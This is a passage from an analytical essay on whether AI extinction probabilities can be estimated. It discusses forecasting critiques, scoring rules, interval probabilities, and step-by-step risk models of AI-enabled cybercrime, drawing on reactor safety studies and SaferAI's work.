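People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as comparisons for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that most of the uncertainty is about those two questions. A reader commenting on the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, proposed meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. As the reader acknowledged, those cases become relevant once AI is smarter than people and separate from them. Much of the forecast consists of estimating whether that will happen.

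They concede that no event has a single correct reference class, and that extinction from AI differs from other events only in degree. So their argument shows that careful people can choose different past cases, get very different answers, and have no agreed way to decide between them. It doesn't show that past cases provide no evidence.

More data would not necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses the example of terrorism, for which researchers have catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years. Deadlier attacks are rarer in a regular way, so the data form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because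 the line fits attacks across about a 1,000-fold range in the number of deaths, and the calculation assumes that it holds across a further 10-million-fold range. A slight downward bend would make the answer at least 1,000 times smaller. The line's steepness also changed over the period, with an exponent that varied from 1.5 to 3, and across the extended range that difference changes the answer by a factor of more than ten billion.

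Scientists extrapolate in much the same way for asteroids, with better reason. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the energy of impacts to their frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin farming worldwide. This is the second kind of defence, in which the number comes from a theory. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computation a human-level system would need, which assume that it needs as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than the physics of asteroids. It also doesn't address whether people would lose control of the system. titotal adds that even for asteroids, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect one.

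Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Tetlock helps to run. It tries to make AI forecasts more like asteroid forecasts by including smaller disasters, from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. We can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones, but how much we learn depends on whether large AI disasters have the same causes as small ones. If an AI takeover would come from abilities that no existing system has, a good record of predicting today's accidents would be weak evidence that takeover forecasts are accurate.

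### What is left is judgment

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile put the probability of extinction by 2100 at least 100 times higher than the superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) at the 25th percentile did.

titotal offers several reasons for such gaps. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that the answer is more than 10,000 and less than 20 billion. A probability of extinction has no such floor, and one in a thousand and one in a trillion can both seem like "very unlikely". Modesty can also lead people astray. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure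 that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

The wording of a question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the second set of answers, or the percentage format may have raised the first, because people rarely use percentages for anything far below 1%. The respondents were members of the public, so the gap doesn't measure how much the wording would change an expert's answer. But agreement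 among experts would not prove much either, because one prominent person's guess can become the number that everyone else starts from, as titotal warns.

### Can a track record identify the best forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that we could trust some forecasters' estimates of AI risk, without understanding their reasons, because they had proved much better than others at forecasting. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, with no evidence, that aliens would land within a year, no one would be persuaded, because elections are too unlike alien landings.

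They add a mathematical argument about scoring. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probabilities of a set of events, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score?

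Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there the difference is small. When the true probability *p* is below 1%, F's average advantage on the logarithmic score is:

p ln(p ÷ 0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.99)

F's advantage averages about 0.000025 per forecast across all events, including those on which F and G would give the same forecast. Luck affects the scores far more, and averaging it out takes a huge number of forecasts.

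But most of that luck comes from an odd feature of the set-up, which is that F and G forecast different events. Someone who happens to be asked about near-certainties will outscore an equally good forecaster who is asked about coin tosses. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by comparing people on the same questions. If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them and the luck cancels out. All that remains is the variation in the gap between their scores, and its variance under the logarithmic rule is also about 0.000025 per forecast. The number of forecasts needed is then:

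N ≈ 1.645² × variance ÷ (average advantage)² ≈ 2.7 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 108,000

(The 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives a 95% chance of F being ahead.) With the Brier score, the average advantage is smaller, but the variance shrinks even more.

| Scoring rule | Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same events |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100 million | Roughly 100,000 |
| Brier | About 1 trillion | Roughly 80,000 |

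A test could use even fewer questions, because F and G agree about the events in 99% of these. If the organisers could pick only events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough. Larger errors would take even fewer questions to detect. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable".

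Nobody can test forecasters on even 300 independent chances of human extinction, and there would be no survivors to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Organisers would have to test people on other rare events, such as volcanic eruptions or the deaths of heads of state, and assume that the skill carries over to AI. This assumption raises the reference-class problem again, and the conclusion about track records depends on that problem far more than on the hundred million forecasts.

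The tournament's organisers tried to avoid the long wait for results with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It worked as well as ordinary scoring in tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but object that the method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. Where there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last tournament's published median.

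### Whether scoring pushes the numbers up

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI extinction estimates are too high, partly because scoring rules penalize low forecasts more heavily than high ones. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. They conclude that it is rational for a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report the higher end.

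This doesn't follow, because the logarithmic rule is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the mean is 5.05%.

| Forecast reported | Expected logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.350 |
| 1% | −0.242 |
| 5.05% | −0.200 |
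| 10% | −0.216 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the low end does much worse than the high end, but the mean beats both. In a footnote, they say that the rule rewards reporting the mean, and suggest that the median may better match what we think of as a person's "true belief". When a range covers several factors of ten, the mean can be far above the median, which makes the reported number look high to someone who expected a typical value. But for a single decision the mean is the right number, as the example of the two urns showed.

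Narayanan and Kapoor also have reasons for suspecting inflation that don't depend on scoring. They argue that people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and that a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. These are plausible explanations of who gives estimates, but we can't use them to work out how far to correct the numbers. titotal lists biases in both directions. Films about killer AI may make a takeover easier to imagine, while people who assume that the future will resemble the present may underestimate any new danger. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters' estimates could also be too low. They set aside the reasons for this because people who want to restrict AI rely on high estimates, and so have to defend them.

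### What a government owes the people it restricts

That allocation of the burden of proof comes from a political principle. A government that limits what people may do has to give reasons, whereas someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't, because people can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the government's reasons can't rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. Researchers and small companies would lose something they value, and the government would have to justify that loss with a probability that nobody can explain.

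This argument would hold even if one of the forecasters happened to be right. It is also why its proponents treat companies differently, since a company that acts on a guess mostly risks its own money. But people who release a powerful model may also endanger others who never agreed to the risk. Those others can ask for a justification too, and telling them "nobody can tell how dangerous this is" is not obviously better than giving the company a doubtful 10%.

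People also interpret these probabilities differently and sometimes misreport them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist at about a thousandth of that. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) draws on their essay to dismiss P(doom) as a hunch expressed as a percentage. She quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates it as an estimate for 2030, which would be a much more alarming claim.

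Defenders of forecasting reply that words are more easily misunderstood than numbers. One person may use "negligible" for 1% and another for one in a million, and neither will notice the disagreement. With numbers, people can also track how opinion changes. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the community's probability of an invasion on the forecasting website Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides of the question.

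Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because wars have precedents and that question was settled within weeks. They recommend forecasting AI's effects on jobs or military spending. A more direct reply is that forecasts of nearer events can test parts of an extinction estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million could each say how likely an AI-enabled cyberattack is to cut off a country's electricity for a day, and how much such an attack would change that estimate. If the attack happens, whoever thought it very unlikely has learned that some part of their picture of AI was wrong. The attack would still not test the step from a blackout to extinction, where most of their disagreement may lie.

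A bare P(doom) also doesn't specify what people are assumed to do about the danger. If someone says 1% because they expect governments to act, their estimate gives governments no reason to do less. Another commenter on the essay points out that for asteroids we can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it, and climate scientists can compare policies with business as usual. AI has no such baseline, because companies already make their systems more controllable to sell them. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless for AI, which is too strong, because a forecaster can give one probability for a world with a particular law and another for a world without it. Most published estimates include neither figure, though anyone calculating a break-even probability needs both.

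Harford doubts that exchanging P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about policy. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, the company could still not have known what to build.

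### Does the uncertainty show that the danger is small?

If nobody can show that the risk is high, nobody can show that it is low either, as the first commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor end the essay by saying that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no reference class or theory behind it, and they don't give it a probability.

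Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* names the mistake of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". The Princeton researchers' essay mostly avoids this mistake. It says governments should act, and recommends policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including very low ones. But the commenter asks why it doesn't also require those policies to help if the risk is high. Readers also see a confidence in the researchers' position that their argument about estimates can't support. Semafor's 2023 interview with them, *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*, introduced them as "confident" that AI poses no existential risk.

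They answer that the two sides don't have equal burdens, because only one wants to restrict other people. This position is consistent, but the conclusion then depends on the political principle. The unreliability of the estimates does not by itself support 0.01% over 10%.

### Using a range instead of a number

People who reject single probabilities still have to make decisions, and decision theorists have developed ways to do so. The best-known starting point is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the colour you have bet on. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whether they have bet on red or black.

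No single probability can explain both preferences. Someone who avoids the second urn when betting on red acts as if the chance of red there is below 50%. If they also avoid it when betting on black, they act as if the chance of black is below 50% too, so the two chances add up to less than 100%. Savage's conditions rule this out, and so does the advice to average over possible values, which gives 50% for each colour because nothing favours either. Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their preferences even after he had explained the conflict.

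An interval probability can describe what they are doing. The chance of red is 50% in the first urn but could be anything from 0% to 100% in the second, and the person gives extra weight to the less favourable end. One way to measure such an interval is to ask someone the prices at which they would buy and sell a bet. If they would pay at most 5 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a disaster happens, and would sell the same bet only for 30 cents or more, their probability runs from 5% to 30%. Between those prices they would neither buy nor sell. An interval fits the many people who can't say whether they would rather bet on an AI catastrophe or on a numbered coupon.

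The simplest decision rule is to choose an option if it does better than the alternatives at every probability in the interval. If a minister puts the chance of a 1,000-unit loss somewhere between 0.01% and 20%, a measure that halves that chance reduces the expected loss by between 0.05 and 100 units. The measure is worth buying at a price of 0.04 units but not at 150. At a price of 1 unit, the rule does not settle the choice, and the minister needs another principle, such as preparing for the worst case.

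Intervals also have drawbacks. The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010 that a person with a wide interval can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet loses $10 if a certain event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and a second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both wins $5 whatever happens. Someone whose interval for the event runs from 10% to 80% can think each bet might lose money on average and, if cautious, may refuse one and then the other. They could avoid this if they knew in advance that both bets would be offered, but governments often don't know which choices they will face next.

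It is also unclear how to choose the ends of the interval. Anyone who can't defend 10% as a probability will struggle to defend 20% as an upper limit, and an interval from 0% to 100% is almost no help in making a decision. Grossi also argues that estimates of doom suffer from uncertainty about what our options would lead to and about whether we have listed all the ways the world could turn out. Widening the interval doesn't resolve the uncertainty about the list, because it doesn't identify any scenarios we have missed.

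### What Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to policy resembles the rule of choosing what works across the whole range, though they don't use interval probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they repeat that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and add that the consequences of policies are just as uncertain, since a restriction might reduce the danger or increase it. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that people with different values can accept, and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Examples are early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more research into how criminals use AI, all of which would be useful whether the chance of extinction is 20% or close to zero.

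Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that other policies help in one case and hurt in the other. Limiting who can have powerful AI might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few companies. Making powerful AI widely available would spread defences, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The better choice depends on the probability of losing control. Suppose, for illustration, that wide availability gains 5 units if AI remains controllable and loses 500 if it doesn't. It is then the better choice only if the chance of losing control is below about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously pursuing policies like wide availability for now, while preparing to change course. Someone who accepted those stakes but thought the chance was 10% would recommend limiting access instead.

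So choosing between these policies involves some view of the probability, even if nobody states it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that no one knows the 5 and the 500 either, and that limiting access might itself cause the catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their broader position, including the idea that we can treat some risks as speculative and give them lower priority.

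Their criticism of forecasts has since grown into a general account of AI, which they plan to publish as a book in 2027, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). In May 2026 they returned to government restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, this time without discussing probability estimates. They argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures. They regard US export controls on chips as modest, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they expect freely available models to catch up within months, and would rather put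 the effort into protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

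## The case for modelling particular AI risks step by step

Protecting hospitals and power grids costs money, so someone has to decide which attacks to prepare for first. People who build risk models think they can already help with that decision, even if nobody can defend a probability for "AI risk" as a whole. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital still has to get into its network, spread through it and lock the files. Police, insurers and security companies have some records of how often criminals managed this before AI helped them much. Experts can then estimate how AI changes each step and state how unsure they are.

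Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is. In their published assessments, AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, and they add safeguards when a model passes a capability threshold. But nobody can work out from a test score how many people will try to use the model in an attack, whom they will target or how much damage they will do.

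### The reactor study and its review

Modellers take much of their method from the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC. No accident at an American nuclear power plant had harmed the public on a large scale, so the analysts had no disasters to count. They used two kinds of diagram to split possible disasters into smaller failures that had happened often enough to count.

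An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards. After a cooling pipe breaks, the analyst asks whether the pumps have electricity, whether the emergency cooling works, and whether the containment building holds. The tree branches at each question, and every path through it is a scenario with its own probability and consequence.

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. The pumps lose power only if the grid fails *and* the backup generators fail. A generator may fail because it won't start *or* because it runs out of fuel. The analyst multiplies the probabilities at each "and" and, when the causes are rare, roughly adds them at each "or". If the grid fails at the wrong moment once in 1,000 times, and each of two generators fails once in 100, the pumps lose power once in 10 million times. The analyst can then use that figure at the "electricity"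 branch of the event tree.

This calculation is right only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

In *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management*, Aven (2010) works through a small event tree for a liquefied gas plant near Stavanger, Norway. There is a 0.5% chance of a gas release. A release has a 30% chance of igniting at once, which in this example harms none of the neighbours. If the gas doesn't ignite at once, there is a 20% chance that it ignites later. A later ignition has a 40% chance of causing a fire that kills five people and a 60% chance of causing an explosion that kills ten. Multiplying along the branches gives a 0.028% chance of five deaths and a 0.042% chance of ten.

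The reactor study did this on a far larger scale. It put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about one in 20,000 a year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites. Critics attacked these figures, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group accepted event trees and fault trees as a sound method and urged the NRC to use them more, but it rejected the study's claim to precision. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought their error bounds were "greatly understated". Its reasons included thin data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a shared cause. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

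Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators had misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human error were important sources of danger, while regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks. The review group had criticised the NRC for not changing its priorities to match. So the study was more useful for identifying which dangers deserved attention than for estimating their total size.

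### A fraud before and after AI

The same arithmetic works for crime. In an invented example, criminals try 200 times a year to trick companies into paying a supplier's invoice to the wrong bank account. Each successful attempt costs the victim $5 million.

| Step | Chance of success, given the earlier steps | With an AI that imitates suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach someone who can change payment details | 50% | 50% |
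| Persuade that person to change them | 20% | 40% |
| Get the payment past the company's checks | 20% | 20% |
| Move the money before the bank freezes it | 50% | 50% |
| All four steps | 1% | 2% |

Without AI, the expected loss is 200 × 1% × $5 million, or $10 million a year. Doubling one step's chance of success raises it to $20 million. Making each of the four steps 20% more likely to succeed would have almost the same effect, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. An evaluator who tested the AI on each step separately might think none of these 20% improvements mattered much.

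Analysts can also use the model to estimate what a defence is worth. If companies phoned suppliers on a known number before paying, the third step might succeed only 2% of the time. The expected loss would then fall to $2 million a year even with AI, so the phone calls would be worth up to $18 million a year.

The expected loss doesn't show how bad a single year can get. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least five succeed in a year, causing losses of $25 million or more, is about 5% without AI and 37% with it. An insurer that could not pay out $25 million in one year would be about seven times as likely to become insolvent with AI, although the expected loss only doubles.

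### Methods for AI systems

The invoice example starts from a crime that someone has already described, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system and looks for ways it could cause harm. Assessors review the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its users and tools allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider what could go wrong both if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system.

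Assessors using this method place each likelihood and severity in a band that covers a factor of ten or more, then use a matrix to convert the two into one of ten risk levels. Bands suit someone who can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance but not from a 2% chance. They also hide changes that fall within a band. If one band ran from $10 million to $100 million, the invoice fraud would stay in it after the expected loss doubled.

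Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want numbers precise enough to support statements such as "there is a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Their method, developed at the non-profit SaferAI, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage from a success.
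3. Estimate these factors for a world where AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of how much AI could help, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if an AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible annual losses.

In the fifth step, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They discuss their answers and reasons as a group, then each gives a second estimate. This is a form of the Delphi method, which nuclear engineers and others use when they have little data.

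The ranges matter because experts tend to give the most likely value, which can be far below the average. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an invoice fraud most likely costs $5 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $39 million, the mean cost is $10 million. The expected loss without AI then rises from $10 million to $20 million a year, the same increase as AI caused in the table.

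In the final step, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so someone who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic in the simulation. Bates's estimate of 1.6% mixed answers from different people, which lost the link between each person's answers to different steps.

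In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Krystal Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network for judging whether AI-enabled cyber threats have passed a level that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability table for each effect. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but in its models each step of an attack depends only on the previous step and a test score. The network Jackson and colleagues propose covers the wider situation, including defences, and analysts can update it as evidence arrives.

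In the invoice example, an analyst might not know whether criminals have an AI that can imitate suppliers' voices. The success rate is 2% if they have one and 0.5% if they don't. The analyst thinks the chance that they have one is one in three, so the average success rate is the original 1%. Over the next year, four of the 200 attempts succeed. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that criminals have the AI rises to about 87%, and the expected loss for the following year rises from $10 million to $18 million.

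Large networks are hard to fill in. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show criminals reacting to a defence that companies introduced in response to them.

### What the cyber models found

SaferAI's group has tried its method most fully on cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Its most detailed example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which a gang copies a company's files, locks the originals and demands payment.

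They estimated that, without AI, ten gangs would make 200 attempts each a year, 6.4% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives losses of $102 million a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying estimates for each step. For example, they gave gangs a 90% chance of collecting a victim's files once inside the network, partly because only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data.

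They checked the result against what criminals earn. A gang of ten would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 a member before costs, which they considered plausible. For the roughly 3,000 people they think work in such gangs, that comes to about $600 million a year, not far from another estimate of $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. No one has as good a check on a P(doom), though errors in two factors could cancel out and still give a reasonable total.

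The effect of AI was harder to estimate. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for the ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, the researchers simulated five experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 different instructions about its background.

In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were sometimes 70% lower. Overall, the increase in risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times what the simulated experts expected. Even the simulated experts' range was wide. With the best AI of October 2025, they thought the most likely number of gangs was 12, but their 5th and 95th percentiles were about 4 and 58.

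In seven of the nine models, the best AI at the time increased the expected loss, most of all for amateur phishing. The expected loss fell in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts said that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for a world without AI. When a few very large losses make up much of the average, narrowing the range lowers it, so part of the fall probably comes from the method.

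Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the models to compare dangers and set priorities, which is also how the reactor study was most useful. These comparisons may also be unreliable, because most of them rely on simulated experts whose errors may differ from one scenario to another. More people have since joined the effort, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found relatively little use of established risk-analysis methods on the most capable AI systems.

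### The scenarios nobody has listed

A model can be right about every scenario it includes and still badly underestimate the danger because it leaves one out. In the invoice fraud example, an analyst who worked only from past crimes would leave out a scenario in which criminals use AI agents to empty a payment network. If this happened once in 100 years and cost $3 billion, it would add $30 million a year to the expected loss, three times the expected loss from the fraud without AI.

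Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line is hard to estimate for AI systems that keep changing. Murray and colleagues say that their method can't model entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack and that these need a different approach.

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other problems. Several people who develop these models helped write the report, so its criticisms come largely from people who want the work to succeed. The discussion suggested that many current models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can help someone choose between defences, but showing that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound.

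The total may not even be a lower bound, because SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up, so a total that leaves out many scenarios could still be too high for the ones it includes.

Participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. Most models treat uncertain factors as independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Adding such connections makes a model more realistic but requires more guesses, since ten factors have 45 pairs that might be connected. Many participants doubted that today's data justify the extra detail.

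Validation is harder still. Flood modellers can compare their predictions with records of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop suggested testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers an AI system, measure how many more tasks they complete with it, and compare the result with the model's assumption for that step. If AI systems estimate the other steps, the assessment may also be circular, because the systems estimating the risk are of the same kind as those that pose it.

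The participants did not settle on one type of model or on how often to update it. They leaned towards using several different models at once, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but rank two defences the same way, and that ranking may be enough for a government choosing between them. But if both models leave out the same scenario, their similar results are not evidence that the scenario is unimportant.

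*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and insurance specialists would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the scenario writers and insurance specialists would repeat the process. Each round should move some disasters from unimagined to imagined.

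The two groups should stay independent, because someone who has just written a vivid disaster story may be a poor judge of how likely it is. The process can also reduce fear. A vague worry has to become a sequence of events before anyone can estimate its probability, and one of those events may turn out to be very unlikely.

The proposal borrows from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the speed and direction of the wind. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers know which buildings and workers they cover near that corner.

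This shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an unprecedented disaster, but the government had told them to assume the attack and did not ask how likely one was. Carpenter and colleagues want specialists to estimate the probability as well. For a new kind of AI disaster, those specialists would have little more evidence than the forecasters whose judgment Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The process also can't show how many disasters no one has imagined, and its proposers accept that it would not remove this deeper uncertainty.

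### Saying how well founded a number is

A probability of 1% may be based on thousands of accident reports or on a guess, and the number alone doesn't show which. In Aven's example, an analyst in the 1970s might have put the chance that offshore oil diving would damage a diver's health over the next 30 years at 1%, because there was no strong sign of a problem. Many divers later became seriously ill. The 1% could have been a fair summary of what people knew at the time, but it didn't show how little they knew.

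Aven therefore wants every risk description to include the knowledge and assumptions behind it. These can greatly change an estimate. When engineers used details of the design to update the first risk assessment of the gas plant near Stavanger, the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths rose by a factor of 56.

One way to report this is to rate the "strength of knowledge" as strong, moderate or weak. Under the criteria Roger Flage and Aven proposed in 2009, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and people understand the process well. It is weak if the assumptions greatly simplify matters, data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or people understand the process poorly. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving this rating alongside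 a probability. They add that the rating describes the evidence, not the quality of the work. A careful assessment of a new danger can therefore get a weak rating.

An analyst could report an expected loss from the invoice fraud of $10 million to $40 million a year, and rate the knowledge behind that estimate as strong for the number of attempts but weak for the effect of AI. A reader would then know which part of the estimate was most likely to change.

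The rating doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the formula for expected loss doesn't use it. Someone who has to decide today can still use the average, but if the decision can wait, a weak rating is a reason to gather more evidence first. The rating also addresses part of the complaint that a P(doom) of 10% looks like an insurer's 10%, but only if people who repeat the number also repeat the rating.

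### From ransomware to loss of control

Murray and colleagues designed their method for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't claim it works for more diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption. So far they have tested it thoroughly only on cyberattacks. The ratings below apply the strength-of-knowledge criteria to four risks.

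| Risk | Where an estimate can start | What experts must judge | Reasonable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against small companies | Surveys of victims, records of ransoms | How AI changes each step | Moderate without AI, weak for its effect |
| A computer worm that does $10 billion of damage | A few past worms | How many attackers AI makes capable, and whether they would act | Weak to moderate |
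| A biological attack with AI's help | Laboratory studies, very few past attacks | Most steps from an AI's advice to deaths | Weak |
| Permanent loss of control of AI systems | Tests of AI behaviour | Nearly every step after the tests | Weak |

Worms are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. John Halstead and Luca Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). They asked about a world in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite hacking tools. In that scenario, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from worms rose to between two and five times its previous level. These estimates assume that AI has that ability. The probability that it does needs a separate assessment, which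 can draw on tests of AI systems.

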